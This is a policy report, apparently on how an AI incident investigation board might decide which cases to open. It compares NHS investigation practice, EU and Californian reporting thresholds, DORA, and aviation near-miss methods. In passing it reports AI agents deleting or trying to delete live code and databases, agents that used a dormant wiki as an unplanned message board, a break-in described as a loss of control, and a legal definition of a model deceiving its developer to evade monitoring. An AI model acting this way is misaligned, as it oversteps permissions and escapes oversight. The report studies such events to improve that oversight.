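Carl Macrae, an academic who advised on setting up HSIB, and Charles Vincent argued for a national investigator that could examine risks across the whole health system. In *Investigating for improvement* (2017), they pointed to national investigators in other industries, which can make recommendations to every organisation that has to act, from front-line providers to regulators.

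Macrae (2019), in *Investigating for improvement?*, wrote that a health investigation body needs clear criteria for deciding which risks to investigate and, once an investigation is under way, which causes to pursue. In his view, it should concentrate on problems that pose the greatest risk to future patients and that no single organisation can easily fix. His examples include staff shortages and badly designed equipment, which involve hospitals, manufacturers, funders and regulators. He warned that without clear criteria, the number of safety problems in health care could overwhelm investigators.

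HSSIB follows this reasoning when it makes recommendations. According to *From safety science to operational reality*, it directs them almost exclusively to national organisations, because correcting a hazard across the whole system takes action at that level. But HSSIB's four selection criteria do not include Macrae's test. Scale is a poor substitute for that test, because every hospital in the country might have a problem that each could fix by itself.

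For AI, the test would favour failures that involve both a developer and its customers. If an agent deletes code because the developer chose a dangerous default, the developer can change the default without a national board's help. But neither side is likely to solve the problem alone if the developer expects customers to restrict the agent's permissions while customers assume the defaults are safe. The test shouldn't be absolute, though, because a developer that could fix a fault might not know about it, or might fix it quietly and leave its competitors to make the same mistake.

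### What 22 investigations had in common

HSIB noticed that similar problems kept coming up in unrelated fields of medicine. It had four reviewers code the findings of its first 22 national investigations and look for themes that recurred. HSIB found three:

- Eight investigations concerned access to care, especially when patients moved between providers.
- Six concerned communication and decision making.
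- Eight concerned checks that staff make at the point of care.

The first two are so broad that investigators would probably find them in any large organisation. The theme of checking is more specific. Surgeons had implanted the wrong parts in joint replacements and the wrong lenses in eyes. Elsewhere, staff had put the wrong patient's details on blood samples. These are very different jobs, but in each the health service relied on people to notice mistakes that better labels, software or equipment could have made less likely. HSIB concluded that asking staff to be more vigilant was ineffective and that the NHS should redesign the systems instead. An investigator who had looked only at hips might have recommended a better label for hip implants. (A coding agent that asks a busy engineer to approve every command relies on much the same kind of check.)

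HSIB acknowledged that the analysis was not a comprehensive account of the most important safety problems, because the cases it had chosen influenced the findings. For example, if its staff preferred cases about equipment, equipment would appear among the themes. HSIB also did not examine whether its 85 recommendations had made patients safer.

That second gap is serious because a fix can fail or create another hazard. The same analysis describes a 2008 warning about hospital staff connecting the wrong bags of fluid to patients. A pressure bag around the fluid hid the label, and the National Patient Safety Agency had found 84 incidents, two of them fatal. Manufacturers developed sleeves that were supposed to leave the label visible, but the mesh on some sleeves covered the second line of text, which staff needed to tell the products apart.

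### Investigating every case in maternity care

From 2018, HSIB's maternity programme instead investigated every case that met the criteria of Each Baby Counts, a programme of the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. Those criteria cover babies who die or suffer severe brain injury after labour at full term. HSIB's investigations replaced the hospitals' own. The maternity programme moved to the Care Quality Commission in October 2023.

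With fixed criteria, neither the hospital nor the investigator can leave out an awkward case, and a family does not have to attract attention to get an investigation. A complete set of cases also lets investigators work out how often a particular failure contributes to harm, which they could not do from a few chosen examples. But the criteria exclude a baby who nearly died and recovered fully, even if the same failure would kill the next baby.

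Learning more about maternity failures does not seem to be enough to prevent them. Hunt told MPs that a review by Dash had counted 430 maternity recommendations in five years. A manager interviewed by Mesinioti and colleagues described a women's and children's division with a list of 20 actions from investigations, many of them still outstanding. Neither the count nor the manager's account measures what HSIB's programme taught, since other bodies also investigate maternity care. But when a service already has hundreds of recommendations, another investigation of a familiar failure is unlikely to help much unless someone acts on those already made.

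### Moving hospitals away from severity alone

Most NHS investigations are local, and from 2010 hospitals chose them under a national policy, the Serious Incident Framework. Its general definition of a serious incident included events with great potential for learning, but the detailed criteria, which ran to almost two pages, focused on deaths, injuries and other harmful outcomes. Trusts had 60 working days to finish most investigations.

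Mesinioti and colleagues interviewed 49 staff at six trusts about how the NHS's policy on serious incidents had worked. One trust reported 44 serious incidents involving pressure ulcers in a single year and had to write 44 reports, in which the same five or six contributing factors often appeared. An employee of another trust said staff sometimes missed subtler signs, such as a ward suddenly having 30 falls in a month. Commissioners and regulators checked whether reports were on time, so trusts concentrated on closing cases. Writing 44 reports on a familiar problem is hard to defend, though staff may have been readier to criticise the policy because the NHS was replacing it when the interviews took place.

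The replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, appeared in 2022 and gives trusts more control over what they investigate and how. HSSIB's *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, from 2025, found that trusts now often hold an "after action review", a structured discussion of what happened, for incidents that would once have required an investigation. Staff liked the flexibility. Some trusts had invested in dedicated investigators, while others provided so little support that employees attended training in their own time.

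Severity still has some influence, because coroners deal with deaths and HSSIB found that their expectations can affect how a trust responds to an incident. HSSIB also suggested that NHS England give trusts practical guidance on choosing a response, so some trusts are evidently unsure how to use their new freedom. These findings come only from interviews with HSSIB's own investigators and educators, who may hear more from trusts that want help.

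There is little evidence yet that the new approach leads to more learning. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* compared reports on mental health incidents from 2022 and early 2023. The 135 solutions proposed in investigations that used the new methods were similar in type to the 57 proposed in investigations that used the old ones. This is discouraging for the new methods, but the comparison did not test whether trusts had chosen better cases to investigate.

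Local investigators also have trouble with failures that involve several organisations. HSSIB found that they often examine only one part of a patient's care, because a single trust struggles to coordinate an inquiry into several providers and the regional health boards have not always been able to help. AI companies that investigated their own incidents would have the same trouble. A deployer can examine the permissions it gave an agent and a developer can examine the model, but finding out why the model was unsafe with those permissions would require records from both companies.

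## Severity of harm as the trigger

In the EU and California, with few exceptions, a company must report an AI failure only once somebody has suffered serious enough harm. A board could use the same threshold to decide what to investigate, and much of the public would probably expect it to. England's hospitals, by contrast, no longer have to choose their investigations mainly by how much harm a patient suffered.

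### What goes into a severity threshold

A severity threshold has four parts: a category of harm, a scale for measuring it, a cut-off on that scale, and a test of whether AI caused the harm. An example is "Investigate when an AI system causes financial losses above $10 million."

Whether an incident passes a severity test can depend on how the test measures harm and what role it requires AI to have played. The Taiwanese romance scam would pass if the test used total losses but fail if it used the average loss per victim. It would probably also fail if the test required that the scam could not have happened without AI, because romance scams existed before voice-changing software.

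The usual causation test is whether the harm would have happened anyway. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a malfunction as causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. It also accepts a likely link between the two. The cause can be indirect. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result, the system has contributed to any resulting harm to the patient.

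Severity works well enough as a trigger when the harm comes from a single event, such as a misread medical scan, but badly when it builds up over many small interactions. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of criteria on ten AI incidents in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* and found that the severity of this kind of harm cannot be judged from a single interaction. For example, if talking to a chatbot over time makes a person ill, nobody can say which conversation did it.

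The Commission's draft also excludes harm caused by wrong or unexpected use, or by users' unexpected errors. A safety board shouldn't copy this exclusion, though it may be fair when a regulator is deciding what a company must answer for. An investigator who had to stop at "the nurse misread the label" would never have reached HSIB's conclusion about relying on staff vigilance.

### The EU's "serious incident"

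Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring and credit scoring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. They have up to 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. The limit is two days for disrupted infrastructure and for serious incidents that also break EU law across several countries.

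The draft guidance gives some idea of what "serious" means. A hospital stay counts, as does extending one. Damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price, which excludes very little, since 5% of a €400 laptop is €20. The damage must also leave the property unfit for its purpose, which is a harder condition to meet. Breaches of fundamental rights count only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. The Commission wants that limit because authorities would otherwise receive reports that need no action from them.

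It is unclear whether anyone has to report under Article 73 yet. The duty came into force on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026). But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk until December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, and until August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Until then, the duty applies to high-risk systems, but the rules for identifying those systems do not yet apply. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) treats the high-risk rules as not yet in force.

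A separate duty, in Article 55, is in force. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

Two of OpenAI's failures in 2026 fell on different sides of the reporting threshold. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July break-in at Hugging Face, which Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, consider reportable, though they warn that future incidents may not be. In September, OpenAI confirmed a Reuters report that a swarm of its agents had written to several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, and used them as a message board. On Hennis's reading, the wiki incident caused none of the four harms. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental rights, and posts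 on a disused wiki fall well short of serious harm to property. No regulator has ruled on the incident, but this reading is hard to fault.

OpenAI said afterwards that its practices for disclosing misbehaviour needed to expand. A board that used the EU's threshold would have investigated the break-in but not the wiki case. In both cases, agents used other people's systems in ways their developer had not planned, and a board would want to know whether the two had a common cause.

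### California and New York

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, uses the term "critical safety incident". FindLaw prints the definition in the state's Labor Code, which covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death, injury or loss of property
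- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have behaved in one of several specified ways, such as evading its developer's control. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists some exclusions, including falls in a company's share price, which do not count as property damage, and risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

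The law's best-known figures, 50 people and $1 billion, apply to only one of its four kinds of event. An event also qualifies if a model escapes its developer's control and injures one person. Deception requires no injury, and Gomez and colleagues identify it as the only trigger in the European and Californian laws that currently applies without confirmed harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights.

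As far as anyone has reported, the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would not count as a loss of control under SB 53, though it plainly was one in the ordinary sense. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the break-in to argue for better requirements on sharing information.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report, according to Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*. A short deadline would help a board reach the evidence while it is fresh, but it doesn't affect which events qualify.

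### If the same line opened an investigation

All of these laws concern notification. Several things would change if a legislature used one of their definitions as the condition for opening an investigation.

The severity threshold affects a board's workload. California's thresholds for catastrophic risk are so high that a board relying on them alone might go years without a case. The EU's threshold is low enough that one patient's longer hospital stay could qualify. A threshold that low is manageable when a provider only has to file a report, but not when the board must fully investigate every case.

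A severity threshold also raises the question of who applies it. *AI Act incident notification*, an article on the EU procedure, notes that uniform assessment is difficult because the reporting party decides whether an incident is serious. If a company wrongly decides that an incident is not serious, the authorities receive no report. If the same decision controlled investigations, the company could also prevent an inquiry into itself. A board would need the power to apply the threshold itself to any event it hears about, from any source. It would also need access to the reports that other agencies receive. Reports made under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services and, according to Counsel Stack, are exempt from the state's public records law.

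Under the EU rules, a provider that doesn't yet know whether a disruption is irreversible should send an initial report and complete it later. A board could similarly open a case on a provisional severity rating and close it if the harm turns out to be minor. If it waited until the rating was certain, the developer might replace the model before the investigation began.

The AI Act requires providers to investigate their own serious incidents and forbids them from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes without first telling the authorities. The draft guidance mentions software updates, overwritten training data and modified logs. A board would want this restriction to apply from the first notification, before anyone has determined how severe the event was.

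### A breach that harms 10,000 people

Severity thresholds can be set at many levels between one hospital stay and a billion dollars. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms, uses several moderate thresholds instead of one very high one. Gomez and colleagues list them as more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, two or more EU countries affected, and a financial impact above €100,000.

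They also point out that a breach affecting 10,000 users could cause documented psychological harm and still fall below California's thresholds. Suppose a counselling app has 80,000 customers in Ireland and Germany, and for three days its AI agent shows some customers' private messages to other customers. The breach affects 10,000 people, 30 of whom need treatment for anxiety or depression, and the company spends €150,000 dealing with it.

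| Measure | This breach | Threshold | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 30, if each illness counts | More than 50 (SB 53) | No |
| Property damage | €150,000, if the costs count | More than $1 billion (SB 53) | No |
| Share of users | 12.5% | More than 10% (DORA) | Yes |
| Number of clients | 10,000 | More than 100,000 (DORA) | No |
| Duration | 72 hours | More than 24 hours (DORA) | Yes |
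| EU countries affected | 2 | 2 or more (DORA) | Yes |
| Financial impact | €150,000 | More than €100,000 (DORA) | Yes |

The breach falls far short of California's $1 billion threshold, which it would pass only if the 10,000 people lost more than $100,000 each on average. But it crosses four of the five DORA thresholds, so a board that required any two or three of them would open a case.

Now suppose the same agent, with the same flaw, exposes 10,000 customers of a company that has 800,000, all of them in Ireland, and the company fixes it in 20 hours at the same cost. The share of users affected falls to 1.25%, and the breach crosses only the financial threshold, although the cause and the number of people exposed are the same. DORA-style thresholds would cover more cases of moderate harm than SB 53's, but they still measure consequences, some of which depend on the size of the company.

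A board would also have to choose its own figures. A large company could easily spend €100,000 on lawyers after a trivial failure. (DORA has another feature that may matter more for finding systemic failures, which is that firms must group related incidents with the same root cause.)

### How reliable are severity ratings?

A severity cut-off is only as reliable as the ratings it is applied to. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) provides the best available evidence on such ratings. It used a language model to rate every incident in the AI Incident Database. The tool first summarised the reports on each incident and identified the harms, then rated the severity of each harm in a separate step.

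Spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed by one or two points from what a human would give for roughly 20% of incidents. A few ratings differed by much more, in some cases because the original reports lacked detail or were inconsistent. Disagreement was more common in categories that depend on how a report describes the harm than in categories where the harm can be counted.

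Mylius called the checks preliminary. They date from April 2025, so newer models may well do better, though even a better model can't supply facts missing from a press article. The checks also treat the human's rating as correct, but two humans might disagree.

An error rate of 20% in severity ratings can distort the board's list of events more than it seems to, because there are usually many more events just below a cut-off than above it. Suppose 20 events in a year belong one level above the cut-off and 100 belong one level below it. If 10% of each group is rated one level too high and 10% one level too low, ten events wrongly move above the cut-off and two wrongly move below it. The board's list then contains 28 events, ten of which shouldn't be there, and omits two that should be.

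The obvious remedy is to have people check the ratings near the threshold, and Mylius's tool makes this easier by recording its reasons for each one. Mylius also separated the two steps because commentary in the original reports had contributed to misclassifications, so the tool rates severity from structured information about the harm alone. Staff who read an angry news story before rating an event may misrate it in the same way, and the board could then unintentionally select events for their publicity rather than their severity.

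### The case for severity

Severity still has advantages over other triggers. People outside a company can often find out whether someone died or how much money disappeared. Vaguer standards leave more room for evasion. Wei and Heim describe how, when the US rules on handing over documents about safety defects were unclear, carmakers denied that defects existed or that the problems had anything to do with safety, and one carmaker later recalled vehicles for exactly the problems the regulator had identified.

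Loopholes have a similar effect. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification rules, and companies then failed to report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. When states closed that loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

A threshold of one death would be hard to get around in this way, but "serious harm to property" would not be. Even when nobody disputes the death, a company can argue that its model didn't cause it. With a severity trigger, most arguments about whether to open a case will probably be about causation. It would help to set a low standard of proof for causation at that stage, such as a plausible link, and leave the rest to the investigation.

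Severity also matters for the board's legitimacy. A board that passed over a death to study a bus that had scraped a wall might be making the right choice, but it would have trouble explaining that to the dead person's family or to the legislators who fund it. The family also has its own claim to an explanation. The company holds the logs, a court will examine liability if somebody can afford to sue, and a safety investigation may be the only way for relatives to learn what happened. That is a reason to open at least a small file on every death in which AI plausibly played a part, even if the board expects to learn nothing from it.

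### Luck

The main objection to using severity as the trigger is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by how sound it was. Two companies might give a coding agent the same dangerous permission, and the agent might delete both companies' data. The company with a recent backup recovers in an afternoon, while the other goes out of business. Under a severity trigger, investigators would examine only the second case, although the failure was the same in both.

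Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. If an AI failure had a 1% chance of causing major harm each time it occurred, and each occurrence were independent, the chance of no major harm in *n* occurrences would be 0.99 to the power *n*. A board that waited for major harm before investigating would therefore have a 61% chance of still waiting after 50 occurrences and a 37% chance after 100.

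Luck determines which company a board investigates, but over enough events it has much less influence on which causes the board finds. If a cause produces *n* events a year, each with probability *q* of grave harm, it will produce *nq* grave events a year on average. A failure that happens 1,000 times a year with a 0.1% chance of grave harm produces an average of one grave event a year, and a failure that happens 20 times with a 20% chance produces four. A board that investigates grave events will therefore tend to find the causes that do the most grave harm, which is a sensible order of priority.

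The reply is strongest for something like road crashes, which are numerous and have causes that change slowly. It is much weaker for AI, because a newly released model has not had time to produce many events of any kind, and developers may replace it before the averages become reliable. The reply also assumes that society can tolerate the first few grave events, which is not true of the catastrophes that SB 53 describes.

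### Harms that fit the scales badly

The incidents that Gomez and colleagues examined included two large, well-documented harms. Users of Grok, the AI system built into the social network X, made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. OpenAI disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people by the paper's count, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

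Neither reached level 4 ("severe") in any category on a five-level scale. Each scored 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to add those scores together. The level descriptions didn't cover the main harms, which were distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity. The scale also didn't account for who the victims were, although a faked sexual image of a child is more serious than one of an adult.

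Adding more categories would help the board see more kinds of harm. None of the ten categories Mylius used in 2025 covered psychological harm, but the EU's draft guidance shows how such a category could be worded. It counts a psychological disease as serious if it keeps a person from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. However, the new categories would be qualitative, the kind on which raters already disagree most, so the board would be less sure of its ratings.

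Harm that never stops would remain a problem even with better categories. With 500,000 people at risk every week, a threshold based on total harm is always exceeded, while one based on individual events might never be. Gomez and colleagues suggest following the approach of banks, which expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI board could watch for an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. If 0.07% of users normally showed signs of crisis and the tolerance were 0.10%, the board would open a case if the rate rose to 0.12% after a new model came out.

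A tolerance based on the normal rate of harm would require developers to agree on what they are counting and to report it continuously. Current disclosures are one-off pieces of research with differing definitions. Even with better data, a chatbot that had always harmed people at a steady rate of 0.07% would never trigger an investigation, because it would never depart from its normal rate. Someone would have to decide separately whether that rate was tolerable.

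### Grave events that teach little

Some terrible events have familiar causes. Investigating them may produce no recommendations, as with the Nevada and California crashes, or many nearly identical reports, as with the NHS's pressure ulcers. A board that had to investigate every grave AI failure in full could have the same problems, especially if criminals using ordinary tools caused most of the losses.

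The best approach is roughly the one the NTSB takes with aircraft accidents, in which severity triggers an investigation but doesn't determine how much work goes into it. Even a short report on a death of a familiar kind respects the family's claim to an explanation. Wei and Heim found that national and international reporting systems in other industries cover severe incidents, as well as incidents that predict greater risks or could teach something to a whole industry.

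### Rating what could have happened

A board could keep the scale but rate potential harm instead of actual harm, as HSSIB does when it grades a possible subject. In one case that Gomez and colleagues studied, security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which programs use to prove who they are. The actual harm rated 2 or 3, but the harm could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the access. With a cut-off of 4, the board would open the case only if it rated potential harm.

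Judging failures by the harm they could have caused removes much of the luck, but it also loses the clarity that made severity attractive. An imaginative rater can describe a way for almost any AI failure to end in catastrophe. A company would describe the mildest plausible outcome, a board that wanted the case would describe the worst, and neither could prove the other wrong.

One way to limit the guessing is to change only one circumstance. If the bus in Toyooka had met a pedestrian where the wall stood, someone could have died, so the incident would rate highly. If OpenAI's agents had posted on a busy wiki instead of a dormant one, they would have inconvenienced some editors for an afternoon. The wiki incident would still rate low, even though OpenAI thought its disclosure practices had to change. It is worth studying because the agents found a way to communicate that nobody had planned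 for, which a scale of actual or potential harm doesn't measure.

Another approach is to replace the rating with a short list of events. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar list for AI, consisting of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. SB 53 counts stolen weights only if the theft leads to death, injury or loss of property, by which time the weights may have been copied many times. A list would count the theft itself. It is almost as easy to apply as a count of deaths and requires no prediction, but it can include only the dangers its drafters have thought of.

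## Near misses as the trigger

Under a severity trigger, a board investigates a harmless event only if someone first rates how bad it could have been. A board could instead treat the near miss itself as a reason to investigate. Aviation authorities have done this for decades, yet the deadliest American air crash in more than twenty years followed thousands of close calls that led to no effective action.

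### Why study an event that hurt nobody?

On 24 May 2013, a Republic Airlines jet was circling to land on runway 33 at Washington's National airport when a military helicopter turned into its path. Both were at an altitude of 400 feet, about 1,100 feet apart, according to FlightGlobal (2026). The jet's captain turned hard right and avoided a collision. In January 2025, another jet on the same approach hit an Army helicopter on the same route, Route 4, and all 67 people on the two aircraft died.

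The pilots in the 2013 near miss survived and could explain what had happened, and one of them sent an account to a NASA-run reporting system. After the 2025 collision, investigators had to work out from recordings what the crews had seen. An AI near miss has a similar advantage, because the data is intact and the staff have less reason to seek legal advice, but they also have less reason to keep the logs. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) notes that it may be hard to identify the aircraft that set off a collision warning if nobody tries until months or years later. Any duty on AI companies to preserve records would therefore have to cover near misses too.

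A near miss also shows which safeguards failed and which one held. In 2013, the controller relied on the helicopter crew to see the jet and pass behind it. The helicopter crew said they had the jet in sight, but the two aircraft kept converging until the jet's crew, flying in daylight, turned away. An investigator could have asked what would protect a jet in the same situation at night. In the 2025 collision, which happened at night, the helicopter crew again reported the jet in sight, and the jet's crew noticed the helicopter about one second before impact.

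Near misses are also far more common than harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues (2016) in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm, and an estimate by Shojania and colleagues (2001) that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Investigators can find patterns in many events that they could not find in one. The NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) reviewed encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near National from 2011 to 2024 and found that two-thirds had happened at night. The darkness could have seemed a coincidence if investigators had looked only at the January 2025 collision.

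### Do near misses and disasters have the same causes?

Much of the argument for studying near misses depends on the common-cause hypothesis that minor and major events result from the same failures. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that injured nobody. Wei and Heim cite a 1999 study for the claim that reducing near misses can also reduce harm. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) compared accidents and near misses on British railways and found that they had mostly the same kinds of cause.

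The standard counterexample is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers after a tower overfilled with fuel. Precautions against injuries such as trips don't prevent overfilling, but an independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

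Both sides can be right, because some types of near miss are much more likely than others to end in grave harm.

Suppose a company's coding agents corrupt a minor file 990 times a year, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of grave harm each time, and try to delete a live database ten times a year, with a 1 in 10 chance each time. The company can expect about 1.01 grave events a year, nearly all from the attempted deletions. Preventing 900 of the file corruptions would cut its near misses by 90% but its expected harm by less than 1%.

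A falling count of near misses is therefore weak evidence that a company is getting safer. A ratio such as 300 to 1 isn't much help to a board either, because it averages over very different kinds of failure. But the board only has to judge whether a particular near miss could have ended in disaster by the same route, as the one in 2013 plainly could. It can do that even if the hypothesis isn't true in general.

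### Listing the events that count

A board can make "could have caused harm" usable by listing events that qualify. Annex 13, the international rule on air accident investigation, defines a serious incident as one whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident, and requires an investigation if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kilograms. Because "high probability" is open to dispute, an attachment gives examples, including a near collision that required an avoidance manoeuvre, a flight that narrowly missed the ground, and a landing on a closed or occupied runway.

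Section 830.5 of the US transport regulations lists the events an operator must report to the NTSB immediately. They include a failure or malfunction of the flight controls, a fire in flight, and a crew member too ill to perform normal duties (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). A duty officer can recognise most of these without asking what might have happened next.

The NTSB has extended the list over time. The Federal Register (2010) records the NTSB's proposals to add landings on the wrong runway, runway conflicts that force someone to act immediately, and certain collision-avoidance warnings. The current list includes versions of all three. The 2025 close call in Chicago fits the entry on runway conflicts.

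The entry on collision warnings shows how a list can miss the event it was meant to catch. It covers "resolution advisories", which are instructions from onboard equipment to climb or descend, when the pilots had to comply to avert a substantial risk of collision. But the equipment does not issue these instructions to an aircraft descending below 900 feet, partly to avoid too many false alarms. The 2025 collision happened at about 300 feet, so two aircraft could come dangerously close at that spot without triggering this warning.

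A list of AI near misses could include any irreversible command that an agent sends to a live system without the required human approval, or a dangerous dose that a medical AI system recommends and a pharmacist catches. Staff could use records to check whether either one had happened. They would still have to add new entries as AI systems failed in new ways.

### Scoring the outcome and the remaining protection

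A risk matrix can cover events that no list mentions. Event Risk Classification (ERC), which aviation safety professionals developed around 2008, scores an event by asking two questions:

1. If the event had escalated into an accident, what would have been the most credible outcome?
2. How effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that outcome?

| Most credible outcome | Effective barriers | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
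|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic accident | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major accident | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the first question, assessors choose the most credible outcome, which may be much milder than the worst one imaginable. For the second, they ignore barriers that had already failed and count the one that stopped the event, along with any behind it. Above the bottom row, each step up in severity multiplies the score by about five. Each step down in protection does the same, except the step from effective to limited barriers, which roughly doubles the score.

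ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), guidance from the UN's civil aviation agency, says the method's results can help an organisation decide whether to investigate. It also says the method was not designed for other industries, and that users first need a model of the barriers in their own field. A board that investigates AI failures would have to build such a model and redefine the outcome categories. In the example below, "catastrophic" means deaths, "major" means a loss that a company cannot reverse, and "minor" means a day's disruption.

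Take the coding agent from earlier in this report, whose command to delete a company's code ran into a lock on the server. The company makes accounting software, so the most credible outcome is the permanent loss of its code, a major accident. The score depends on why the command failed:

- The company locks every live server as a matter of policy and regularly tests its backups. The barriers are effective, and the event scores 10.
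- An engineer happened to lock the server that afternoon for unrelated maintenance, and nobody has ever tested the backups. The barriers are minimal, and the event scores 100.
- There was no lock or backup at all, and the network connection dropped just before the command arrived. Only luck protected the company, so the event scores 500.

The company lost nothing in any of these cases, so a trigger based on actual harm would treat them alike. A board that opened cases at a score of 100 would investigate the last two. If the company ran an ambulance dispatch service and people could die without its software, the accidental lock would score 500.

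The matrix has a serious weakness in finding systemic failures because each score covers only one event. If the developer had shipped the agent to a thousand customers with permission to delete, and all of them had good locks, each blocked command would score 10 and the board would investigate none of them. The board could add the scores, as ICAO's *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* (2021) recommends for identifying safety issues. A thousand scores of 10 would total 10,000, four times the highest score for a single event. The total depends on somewhat arbitrary numbers, and the board could calculate it only if customers reported the commands their locks had blocked.

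*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) set out a similar scheme for European aviation. Assessors determine the severity of the potential accident, use a barrier model to estimate its probability, and combine the two into a risk score, which is not determined by the actual outcome. Under ERC, each organisation adapts its own barrier model, whereas the European scheme supplies a common one. A board comparing reports from many AI companies would also need a common model. Otherwise, a company could lower its scores by overstating the strength of its safeguards.

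Another limitation, according to ICAO, is that ERC assumes accidents develop in a linear sequence. This assumption fits a delete command that passes one safeguard and meets the next, but not OpenAI's agents posting messages to each other on a dormant wiki, where there was no series of safeguards and no obvious accident at the end. ERC would probably give that event a score of 1.

### The warnings before the Washington collision

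The table gives the NTSB's main figures on close calls near National airport. The categories overlap, so the counts can't be added together.

| Events near National airport | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
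| Airplane within 1,000 feet of a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 |
| Airplane within 500 feet of a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |
| Automated reports of potentially risky operations | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 |

Radar data showed that 49% of helicopters on Route 4 had exceeded its altitude limits at least once (Price, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*).

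Some people who could have reduced the risk did not have this information. The Army did not take part in the main programme for sharing aviation safety data, and helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off collision warnings in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

The FAA had much more data but did not recognise the danger. Its staff reviewed the 874 automated reports largely to see whether anyone had broken a rule. They classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls during the period.

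Controllers at the airport recognised the risk. A working group formed after the 2013 near collision proposed moving or removing Route 4, but the FAA did not act. The group also asked for warnings about "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, and Homendy quotes the FAA as refusing because hotspots are "associated with ground or surface movement". The NTSB's probable cause for the later collision included the FAA's failures to evaluate the available data and to act on recommendations.

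The warning was less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. During the 39 months covered by the first two rows, the airport handled 944,179 commercial departures and arrivals, or about 11,000 for each of the 85 closest encounters. Close encounters had no standard definition, and early estimates of their number conflicted. But the 2013 event could be recognized as a warning without statistics. The FAA's own database rated it "critical", and it would plausibly score 500 on the ERC matrix, the score for a catastrophic outcome with minimal protection remaining.

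A rule requiring an independent investigation of that event might have drawn attention to the route twelve years before the collision, but it would not have guaranteed a change. The FAA removed the relevant section of Route 4 in March 2025, within a week of the date on the NTSB's urgent report, but that report followed 67 deaths. A report on a near miss would have had less political force.

### Too many alarms and too few reports

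The obvious objection to a near-miss trigger is that it would produce too many cases. If the ratio of 300 near misses to one harmful event held for AI, and each of the roughly 575 entries added to the AI Incident Database in a year were a harmful event, there would be about 170,000 near misses a year. Both assumptions are shaky, but any board would struggle to review even a tenth of that number.

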